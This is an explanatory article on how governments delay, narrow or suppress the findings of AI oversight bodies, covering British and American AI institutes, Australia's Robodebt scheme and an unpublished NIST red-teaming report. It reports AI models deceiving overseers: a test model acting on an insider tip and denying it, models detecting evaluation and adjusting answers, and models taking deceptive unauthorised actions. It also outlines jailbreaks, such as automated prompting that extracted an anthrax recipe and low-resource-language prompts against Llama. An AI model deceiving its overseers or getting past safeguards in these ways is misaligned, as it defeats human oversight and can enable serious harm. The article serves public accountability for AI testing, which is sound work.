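# Political capture of AI oversight bodies: how governments delay, narrow or suppress findings

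## What AI oversight bodies do and where politics can enter

An AI oversight body is an organisation whose job is to test, audit or investigate AI systems and report its findings, whether or not it has enforcement powers. Governments run or fund most of the bodies that test the most capable models, so office-holders can influence what these bodies examine, who leads them and what they publish. Political capture begins when this influence becomes control of the work, and the findings serve the interests of the people in office rather than the body's mandate. A finding is a conclusion that the body draws from evidence. How to respond to it is a policy decision for ministers, so an elected government that reads an alarming test result and decides to do nothing has not captured the body.

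The problem is older than AI. Inspectors of nuclear sites, chemical weapons and sanctions met it long before anyone tested a language model.

### Evaluations and the people who run them

Most AI oversight starts with an evaluation. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) defined this as assessing what an advanced AI system can do, and listed four techniques. Automated assessments put large sets of questions to a model. On 101 microbiology questions, the institute saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to get past a model's safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a goal and record what it does. In one demonstration by Apollo Research, a model running a fictional company's share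 portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time, and often denied it when its manager asked.

Such a result describes what a model did under particular test conditions. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

State institutes do much of this work. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It was called CAISI during most of the events that made it controversial. Japan, Canada, France, India, Singapore and China also have institutes, and CEPA, a think tank, also lists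 Germany, Brazil and Israel.

Regulators are rarer. The main one for advanced models is the European Commission. Its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report of the same name. The expert report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), comes from a third kind of body, a panel that assesses other people's evidence and runs no tests. More than 100 experts guided the expert report, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

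Private auditing is still mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside firms with secure access to non-public information should check developers' safety claims, so that the public need not rely on companies' word or on governments having enough expertise. Politics could also enter through licensing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) surveys American bills that would license such auditors. Under an Ohio bill of December 2025, they would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would make CAISI the main licensing authority, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced that July, would have auditors licensed by the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so an administration that disliked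 an auditor's findings would presumably have some influence over whether that auditor stayed in business.

Testing a model requires access to it, and most state institutes have no right to that access. This arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised Britain early access to their new models before the summit. Most governments had chosen not to write binding rules at the time, and the promise took the place of a law. A year later Ilott and Leung reported that the government planned to give Britain's institute, AISI, a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards "power and independence". In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no legal power to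 compel companies and relies on their goodwill. The American agreements are also voluntary and have no basis in statute, according to The Next Web.

These institutes also have little formal independence, meaning legally guaranteed freedom from instruction. In 2024 the British institute described itself as "an independent evaluator" in the same document that placed it inside the science ministry. It may have more independence in practice, but that depends on the habits of the people in charge.

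### One evaluation, from mandate to publication

Suppose that a state institute inside a science ministry wants to know whether a new model helps unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks. The model's developer has just promised to build a large data centre in the country, and the minister has staked her reputation on the deal. (In the United States her part would fall to a cabinet secretary or a White House official.)

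The *mandate* comes first. It is the document that sets out which risks the institute may study, and the minister can rewrite it. If she confines the institute to state-backed attackers, the test of unskilled users never begins. Mandates are usually public, so such a change is easy to trace, but there is no record of what the missing tests would have found. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology press release that gave AISI its present name, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the same drift from safety towards security in the American centre.

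A minister usually controls the *appointment* of the body's head, and can pick a loyal candidate, dismiss an awkward one, or leave the post empty so that an acting head with no security of tenure signs the report. The minister can also give the body's leaders second jobs. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to him and to the technology secretary. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a similar pairing a year later, this time with a post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Neither notice is evidence of interference, and the arrangement gives testers access to senior politicians, but it also means that one person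 helps to produce findings and advises the politicians whom those findings may embarrass. Appointments are recorded in dated notices, but the reasons for a dismissal are much harder to find.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a body that would judge who really controls advanced AI, reduces independence to who can remove a member and who pays them. The treasury funds the imaginary institute, which gives the minister a less visible means of influence than dismissal. She can let the cyber team shrink while the total budget grows. Totals are easy to follow, but they don't show which team lost staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120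 million for AISI in October 2026.

Politics can enter next through *access*. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, so a minister who doesn't want an evaluation can decline to press for access. A foreign government can also intervene. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews; the British testers got access back after 17 days. Such a request may be a single phone call, and the public learns of it only if somebody talks to a reporter.

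Politicians can influence *testing* by controlling the time available, though they seem to have the least to do at this stage. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it produced a recipe. With an earlier deadline, the record would have shown a refusal. The same team needed about six hours to break the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model. A minister can therefore get a reassuring result without changing the report, by bringing the deadline forward or moving two engineers to another project. This leaves evidence in test logs and internal emails, but AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, so an outsider would struggle to tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

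If the tests still go badly for the model, the minister's advisers may ask for softer wording during *drafting*, when staff write up the test logs. Scientific uncertainty makes such requests easier to justify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites work in which models detected that they were under evaluation with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers, so even an honest author has to qualify the results. An adviser can ask for one more caveat, or have a number moved from the summary to an annex, without making any sentence false. Successive drafts would show the change, provided that the institute keeps them and an inquiry, a court or a leak makes them public.

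*Clearance* is the review of a report by officials outside the oversight body before it can be published. Security officials look for secrets, lawyers look for the developer's confidential information, and the minister's office also reads the report. Any of them can object or fail to reply. If someone logged when the report went out and when it came back, those dates show how long clearance took.

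At *publication*, the last stage, the minister can forbid the report, postpone it, or release only a summary. Audit offices often escape this control where the law lets them publish their own reports. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, cites anonymous sources who said that administration officials had told CAISI to halt its public reports. Outsiders notice a missing report only if they knew one was due. A deletion is easier to spot. In May 2026 Reuters found that the US Commerce Department had removed an announcement of testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* notes that Reuters could not establish why.

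### Delay, scope restriction, suppression, anticipatory withholding

Interference at any of these stages usually takes one of four forms, which the imaginary cyber evaluation can illustrate.

- *Delay* means holding a finding back until it can no longer affect the decision it bears on. The report comes out a week after the minister signs the data-centre contract.
- *Scope restriction* means narrowing what a body may examine, so that an unwelcome finding never comes into being. The new mandate leaves out unskilled attackers.
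- *Suppression* means ordering a body to keep an existing finding from the public or to strike it from a report. The minister's office tells the institute to file the report and say nothing.
- *Anticipatory withholding* means that a body or its superiors hold a finding back because they expect political displeasure, without an order from anyone. The director reads about the data centre in the newspaper and puts the report in a drawer.

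Some of these forms of interference are harder to prove than others. Suppression requires an order, so whoever received it is a witness. Delay nearly always has a plausible innocent explanation, since reviews do run late. Scope restrictions are often public, but nobody can say what the missing test would have found. Anticipatory withholding may leave no document, and the only witnesses are the people who did it.

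### Political capture and capture by industry

The older literature on capture is mostly about companies. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes its definition from Carpenter and Moss: a captured regulator works for the companies it supervises, or for some other special interest, instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI is prone to capture because innovation is rapid, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are heavily concentrated. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the institutes have to work closely with developers to get access to models, and that this closeness can reduce willingness to enforce rules.

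Political capture benefits the government rather than industry. Companies influence a testing body through the information and access they provide and the prospect of jobs for its staff, while ministers can use their control over its mandate, appointments, budget and clearance to publish. The two kinds of capture therefore need different remedies. If an institute had a legal right to test models, it would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but a minister could still hold back its reports. If anything, ministers would have more reason to control an institute with real powers.

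Political and industry capture can overlap. Critics of the closer ties between the American centre, CAISI, and the White House told the Associated Press that officials might mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, in which case politicians would be acting on the industry's behalf. But the two can also occur separately, and an account of capture that looked only for company influence would miss some cases. By August 2026, CAISI's public reports had halted, while OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was asking policymakers to give it more money and support.

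### Legitimate control, and how to tell it from capture

Governments have good reasons to control some of what these bodies do. The most obvious is to protect classified material. When it set up its institute, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A report on those tests can reveal that knowledge. Some details would also help attackers, such as a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe from a model, which is dangerous no matter who publishes it. Participants in a discussion summarised by the AI Security Institute left open how much evaluators should share about their methods. Governments also have reason to protect commercial secrets, because developers lend unreleased models voluntarily and would stop if their secrets leaked.

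Accountability to voters is the hardest of these reasons to limit. Ministers answer for public money, so they can reasonably decide whether an institute studies cyberattacks before bias. Some observers told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the American centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. But while accountability lets ministers set priorities and policy, it doesn't justify changing what a test found.

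Four questions help to separate such control from capture.

1. Has the government stated its reason?
2. Is the restriction limited in time and extent?
3. Does it apply equally to welcome and unwelcome findings?
4. Can anyone outside the government check it?

The New York Times agreed to leave the chatbot's name out of its report on the anthrax exercise and gave safety as the reason. The restriction covered only that detail, the embarrassing result appeared in full, and a newspaper had watched the test. AISI's general rule on publication is looser. In 2024 the institute said that it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. The rule gives a reason for withholding results, but "sensitive" is vague, there is no time limit, and outsiders cannot see what was withheld.

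Equal treatment needs the most care to assess, because an alarming finding can still be welcome to the government. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken deceptive, unauthorised actions during its tests, some directed at real people, and the AI minister defended the disclosure in a statement to The Indian Express. This counts in the institute's favour, since it depends on both companies for access. The evidence from that November is weaker. AISI warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, and he asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he was also using the letter to argue for an international agreement on AI, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* shows,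 so its release reveals little about what Downing Street would do with a letter that undercut its policy.

An outside check on AI oversight failed in the United States. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

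A restriction that fails all four questions may still be the result of clumsiness, since officials classify too much out of habit as well as calculation. The test also misses cases where a director quietly decides not to release a report, because that leaves no restriction to examine.

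## Robodebt: an automated debt system and the reviews that failed to stop it

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Lawyers, an ombudsman and a consultancy all had a chance to stop it. Their failure is unusually well documented because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel witnesses, took sworn evidence from 115 people, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reprints the Royal Commission's findings against them, adds a long trail of emails, and reaches milder conclusions about four of the six.

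The scheme involved no machine learning. It divided one set of income figures by 26 and compared the result with another set, which anyone could check. But a reviewer still depended on the government for what an AI evaluator needs from a developer: an accurate account of how the system works, its error rate, and any internal warnings. The Royal Commission treated the problem as a general one and proposed a body to audit automated decisions across government, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

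Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and the law behind it.

### How income averaging created false debts

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only their annual earnings. Human Services combined the two sets of figures.

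1. It took a person's annual employment income from tax records.
2. It divided that income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it asked the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, it demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The system spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Although the tax office's figure and her own reports are both correct, the system calculates that she failed to declare A$13,000. Unless she can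 prove otherwise, she is charged a false debt equal to whatever part of her benefit a person earning A$1,000 a fortnight would not have received.

Averaging does little harm to someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some of them needed six-year-old payslips.

### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services developed the scheme in late 2014. That December, lawyers at Social Services advised that the legislation did not support using annual tax data to work out fortnightly entitlements. In a February 2015 brief, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the law would have to change. It also projected 866,857 reviews of benefit recipients and savings of about A$1 billion.

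By 25 March, when the proposal reached the cabinet committee that approves spending, it mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The conduct of Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, explains much of this omission. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he deliberately told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. He admitted to its investigators that he had drafted the amendments that gave this impression. The Commission found that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not extend this finding to the cabinet committee because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was necessary.

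The Royal Commission found that in 2017 Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of Human Services, dishonestly held back advice that averaging was unlawful, because she expected senior executives not to want it. If so, this was a clear case of anticipatory withholding. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her of corrupt conduct. Its report includes an email from February 2017 in which she told a colleague that officials had always been free to average when they lacked better information. If she sincerely believed this, she was giving bad advice, not withholding advice she knew to be right.

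### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. After receiving many complaints about the scheme, the office opened an investigation on its own initiative on 10 January 2017, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Human Services paused the scheme that month, so the Ombudsman had a real chance to end it.

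Social Services quickly obtained a more favourable legal opinion. On 16 January, the day of its first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, an official telephoned Anne Pulford, one of the department's lawyers. Pulford later testified that the official had conveyed a business need for some legal justification for averaging when no other information was available. Eight days later she advised that averaging was lawful as a last resort, but noted that she was writing in general terms and did not know what data the department was using. The Royal Commission concluded that her advice was wrong and that pressure on her had influenced it.

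On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, old or new. Pulford found the 2014 advice and pointed it out to the policy team, which at first argued that the request didn't cover it. Pulford and her branch manager disagreed, and the team drafted a letter to go with both the 2014 and 2017 advice. But the version that reached Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, on 23 February contained only the 2017 advice. She replied 35 minutes later that it was "fine to go".

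The omission came to light the next day. Human Services had already given the Ombudsman the 2015 ministerial brief, which mentioned advice from Social Services that the law would have to change. The Ombudsman's staff asked for that advice. Social Services handed over the 2014 document and said that its lawyers had considered a different proposal, and that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet their concerns. The first draft of this explanation was more candid, conceding that nobody was sure whether the scheme had changed or Social Services had originally misunderstood it. Catherine Halbert, the manager responsible, replied that she thought both had happened.

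The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and giving an explanation she knew was misleading. It cleared Halbert, who had taken over the subject a few weeks before Christmas and relied on what colleagues told her.

Human Services, meanwhile, was trying to shape the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman's office sent it an outline on 30 January. Michael Robinson, a Human Services official, told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste whatever wording the department supplied. Another official, Jonathan Hutson, wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. A third, Malisa Golightly, complained that the Ombudsman was exceeding his remit. The Canberra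 Times reported that Jason McNamara, also of Human Services, later told the Royal Commission he had tried to influence the Ombudsman and counter bad press.

Some of this was ordinary, since agencies often comment on drafts about themselves, and Hutson and Golightly thought the outline repeated mistakes from the newspapers. But the complaints were about accuracy and fairness, and a department that wants the sections on those subjects removed is doing more than correcting errors. The emails are stronger evidence of what the department intended than of what it achieved. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) presents co-writing as a fact in its headline, though Robinson had described it as an opportunity.

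The Ombudsman was also in a stronger position than most AI testing institutes, which depend on developers' goodwill. Pulford had reminded her colleagues that the Ombudsman could formally demand documents and that they would have few grounds to refuse. The Ombudsman's staff had noticed that the legal advice from Human Services assumed a human decision-maker and did not address full automation. The office had a draft passage on legality. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left it out, and the Royal Commission criticised him for that and for failing to get the question resolved, according to The Canberra Times.

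His report came out in April 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that he found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy, but the Royal Commission blamed him for abstaining from comment and being unclear. The scheme resumed, and Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used the report to defend it. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation had done "more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. The government kept averaging until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of it did not comply with the law.

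### The consultants' report

In early 2017 Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme and help with its operational problems, although The New Daily (2023) attributes the commission to Tudge. A minister in the next government later gave parliament a chronology, which appears in the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*. PwC presented slides in mid-May, a format preferred by the minister at the time, a former consultant. By the end of May it had a draft report of about 93 pages, which it promised to deliver on 2 June but never did. According to Crikey (2023), the department still paid PwC A$853,859, which the firm promised to repay after the Royal Commission drew attention to it.

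PwC said Human Services had told it the slides were enough. InDaily (2023) reported that the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said the evidence on this from Shane West, a PwC partner, "challenges credulity", and suggested that somebody might have given "a nod and a wink" to bury the report. Her sealed findings stated that Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior civil servant, had told a PwC employee not to provide a written report, so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful.

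If so, this was suppression by spoken instruction. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, received eight documents that contained none, and cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. The lack of a record proves little, because there would be none whether the order was spoken or two busy parties let the contract lapse.

### What ministers and officials said in their defence

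In 2017 Human Services' main defence was that averaging was not new. Karen Harfield, one of its managers, wrote that the department had assessed income in the same way for many years and averaged only when it had no other information. Part of this was probably true. But long use could not make averaging lawful, and the new scheme applied it automatically to anyone who failed to produce evidence, on a far larger scale than before.

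Wilson testified that she was surprised to learn in January 2017 that Human Services was averaging income, because she believed it had accepted her department's objections two years earlier. Her surprise could explain why she sought new legal advice, but it does less to justify withholding the earlier advice from an investigator who had asked for it.

Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue and found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled. But the anti-corruption investigators later blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). As prime minister, he had apologised in parliament for the distress the scheme caused, without admitting legal liability.

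None of the findings against the six people describes a minister ordering anyone to mislead the Ombudsman. Robodebt is therefore a case of political capture only if senior civil servants count as office-holders. They should, because they had the same interest in a favourable report as their ministers. Halbert recalled that ministers were publicly praising the scheme before she had been briefed on it.

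### Money repaid and consequences for officials

Estimates of the scheme's reach vary, partly because they count different things. The New Daily reported that the government recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people. More people received demands. Bill Shorten, who became government services minister in 2022, put the figure at 433,000 people and about A$1.2 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* gives A$1.76 billion as the sum recovered, but this is more likely the total the government demanded.

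In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop a further A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement of A$475 million, subject to court approval, which brought the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The scheme was supposed to save about A$1 billion. The Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

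Holding officials to account took much longer. In April 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate any of the six referrals. Its inspector then found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An outside lawyer, Geoffrey Nettle, reopened the matter. The investigation began in April 2025 and led to findings against Withnell and Wilson in March 2026.

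Neither will face prosecution on this evidence, because their most damaging admissions came from the investigation's own hearings, and Australian law bars prosecutors from using such testimony in a criminal trial. Without Wilson's admission that she had probably left out the 2014 advice, for example, a jury could reasonably doubt that she had done so. The hearings were also private, and the Independent Australia opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objected that politicians in New South Wales had gone to prison after giving evidence to the state's anti-corruption commission in public.

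The commission made no recommendations. It noted that the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on cabinet submissions and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, including a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

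## The US red-teaming report that was never published

In October 2024 a group of outside researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise the US government helped organise. They found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards and wrote a report, which the government never released. The Robodebt emails came out because a royal commission could compel witnesses, but most of what the public knows about this report comes from an August 2025 Wired article by Will Knight, who relied largely on unnamed sources.

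The agency involved, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is part of the Commerce Department and develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance for industry. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was also part of NIST. But the exercise grew out of a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ran, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024).

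### How red teaming works

In red teaming, testers try to get past a system's safeguards. The practice comes from cybersecurity, but attacking a chatbot may require only ordinary language. A tester asks for something the chatbot should refuse, then tries again in another language or with an invented excuse. Because testers adapt to the chatbot's answers, they can find failures that a fixed list of test questions would miss.

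The results depend on who the attackers are. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, and *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that judgement as still deeply subjective. At one public event, judges spent an entire weekend assessing the submissions by hand.

AI companies employ most of the people who can do this work at scale. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the members of in-house teams are often too alike, and that these teams favour the company's categories of harm over those its users might name. Their remedy was to recruit attackers from the general public. The researchers include staff of Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the Arlington exercise with NIST.

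### From an online contest to Arlington

Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) announced the contest that August and named NIST as Humane Intelligence's partner. Anyone in the United States could enter the online first round, and companies could volunteer their AI office software for testing in the second. According to Kennedy and colleagues, 457 people enrolled.

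In the online tasks, contestants tried to make a television chatbot give away plot twists, a meal planner suggest food that would harm the user, and a travel assistant recommend impossible routes. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. In the instructions, which NIST (2025) later published, a spoiler represents private or dangerous information, a bad recipe represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents any confidently worded falsehood.

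The second round took place at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), which ran from 24 to 26 October. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers picked the team from the 30 best scorers online. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises the Wired article, gives the number of researchers as about 40. Four companies had submitted systems, including Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, a firm now owned by Cisco. Company representatives attended.

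The organisers split the researchers into two teams and asked them to make the systems misbehave in ways that fell under six categories of risk, then say whether the categories were a useful guide. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, a profile of the risks of generative AI, so the researchers were testing the government's own guidance as well as the companies' products. NIST had issued the final version of the profile three months earlier, on 26 July 2024, as a companion to its broader AI Risk Management Framework, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

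### What the researchers found

Only a few of the 139 methods have become public, and only in outline. Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Researchers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the exercise also covered disinformation and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI tools.

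The number 139 is hard to interpret because it counts only the methods that worked. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, the split between the four companies' systems, or how many of the methods could have led to serious harm. A determined team will nearly always find something in two days. The Llama result is more informative because it points to a specific weakness that a developer could fix and a later tester could check.

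The researchers reportedly found some of the risk profile's categories too vague to use in practice, which may have been the more awkward finding for NIST. The Decoder doesn't name the categories. Kennedy and colleagues had expected something like this. They designed the exercise partly in response to the complaint that popular lists of AI harms are too general to apply without knowing where a system will be used and who will use it.

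Results from NIST's ARIA pilot illustrate the difficulty of classifying chatbot conversations. Trained annotators read conversations about television, meals and travel and judged whether the chatbot had broken its rules. Before calibration, they recorded 185 violations, 445 cases without one, and 111 in which they could not tell. A category such as unhealthy emotional attachment must be considerably harder to apply than a rule about plot spoilers.

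### Who held the report back

Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. None appears to have named who made the decision, and the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

The timing fits their account. Donald Trump won the presidential election less than two weeks after the exercise and took office on 20 January 2025. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one of the researchers writes that the team's report never came out, adds that "it was January 2025", and leaves readers to infer the reason. President Biden was still in office until the 20th, so if officials shelved the report before then, they were guessing what his successor would dislike. Wired's sources spoke of an *incoming* administration, which suggests that officials shelved it before the inauguration.

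On this account, the report was withheld in anticipation of the next administration. Trump's team had no authority over NIST before the inauguration, so it could not have given a binding order, and nobody has reported an informal one. One of Biden's appointees could have ordered NIST's staff to withhold the report, but that appointee would still have been acting on a guess about the next administration. The 2026 halt to CAISI's reports was different because anonymous sources attributed it to an instruction from officials already in power.

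Other explanations deserve some weight. A former NIST employee told Wired that getting such studies out had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The report may therefore have been stalled before Trump became a consideration. One anonymous participant suspected that officials suppressed it because they were hostile to work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which would put more of the blame on the new administration. Another theory is that the government had lost interest in everyday harms and wanted to concentrate on weapons of mass destruction. Unless someone at NIST told them the reason, participants could only guess at it. The former employee was better placed to know, at least about how NIST handled such papers.

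The companies could also have objected, since few firms want the government to publish a list of ways to break their products. There is no evidence that any of them did, but the public record is too thin to rule this out.

The organisers have been guarded too. In an October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues attributed the Arlington exercise to Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had named NIST more than a year earlier and they thank colleagues there in the same paper. The acknowledgements also mention partners who chose to remain anonymous, which suggests that somebody still preferred not to be associated with the exercise, but Kennedy and colleagues don't say who or why.

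Biden's officials shelved the report out of caution in January 2025. Whoever made that decision, the Trump administration has since had more than a year and a half to reverse it.

### The new administration's priorities

If the officials were guessing, their guess looked shrewd by the summer. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the centre's new name, CAISI. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on the job of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

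The institute's testing priorities changed less than its new name suggests. A few weeks after the Arlington exercise, the Biden administration had put the institute in charge of a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI, with members from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks among the taskforce's subjects. So if a preference for studying such threats over everyday harms helped to keep the report from being published, that preference did not begin with Trump. The biggest change in 2025 was to the institute's stated purpose, which now included promoting the industry whose products it tested.

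The following month, in a section on protecting free speech, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The Decoder found it ironic that the same plan called for the kind of red teaming that the government had carried out in Arlington and then kept quiet about.

A government can want to know whether a chatbot will help a terrorist without caring whether it spreads misinformation. But the Arlington researchers had tested for both, using a companion to the framework that the White House wanted to rewrite. Publishing their report would have put NIST's name on findings about disinformation just as a government hostile to such work took over.

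An elected government is entitled to change voluntary guidance, and this one did so openly, in a published plan that gave its reasons. But removing a subject from the framework still restricts scope if testers then stop looking for it. It is unclear how far this has gone. In the summer of 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was still available, with a notice that it was being revised at the White House's request. The plan calls for changes to the main framework but doesn't mention the generative AI profile that the researchers used.

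NIST's later publications also give some reason to doubt that the Arlington report was too dangerous to release. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 with Trump in office, reports on the programme's pilot, which tested seven applications from five organisations. It includes red-teaming results, and its printed instructions still mention harmful bias. In September 2026 NIST followed it with a manual for planning more evaluations of the same type. The new administration evidently tolerated red teaming and even a passing mention of bias.

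The pilot report was much easier to publish, however, because it concerned recipes and television plots, and its sample results identify the applications only as A, B and C. A report on how to get Llama to discuss joining a terrorist group would have named and embarrassed a large American company. Still, officials seem to have withheld it because they expected the new leadership to object, without testing whether it would have objected to the report or to an edited version.

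### What was lost, and what has appeared since

Some secrecy would have been reasonable, at least until the developers had fixed the faults. But NIST could have left out the exact prompts and published the number of attempts, the types of failure and the verdict on the risk categories.

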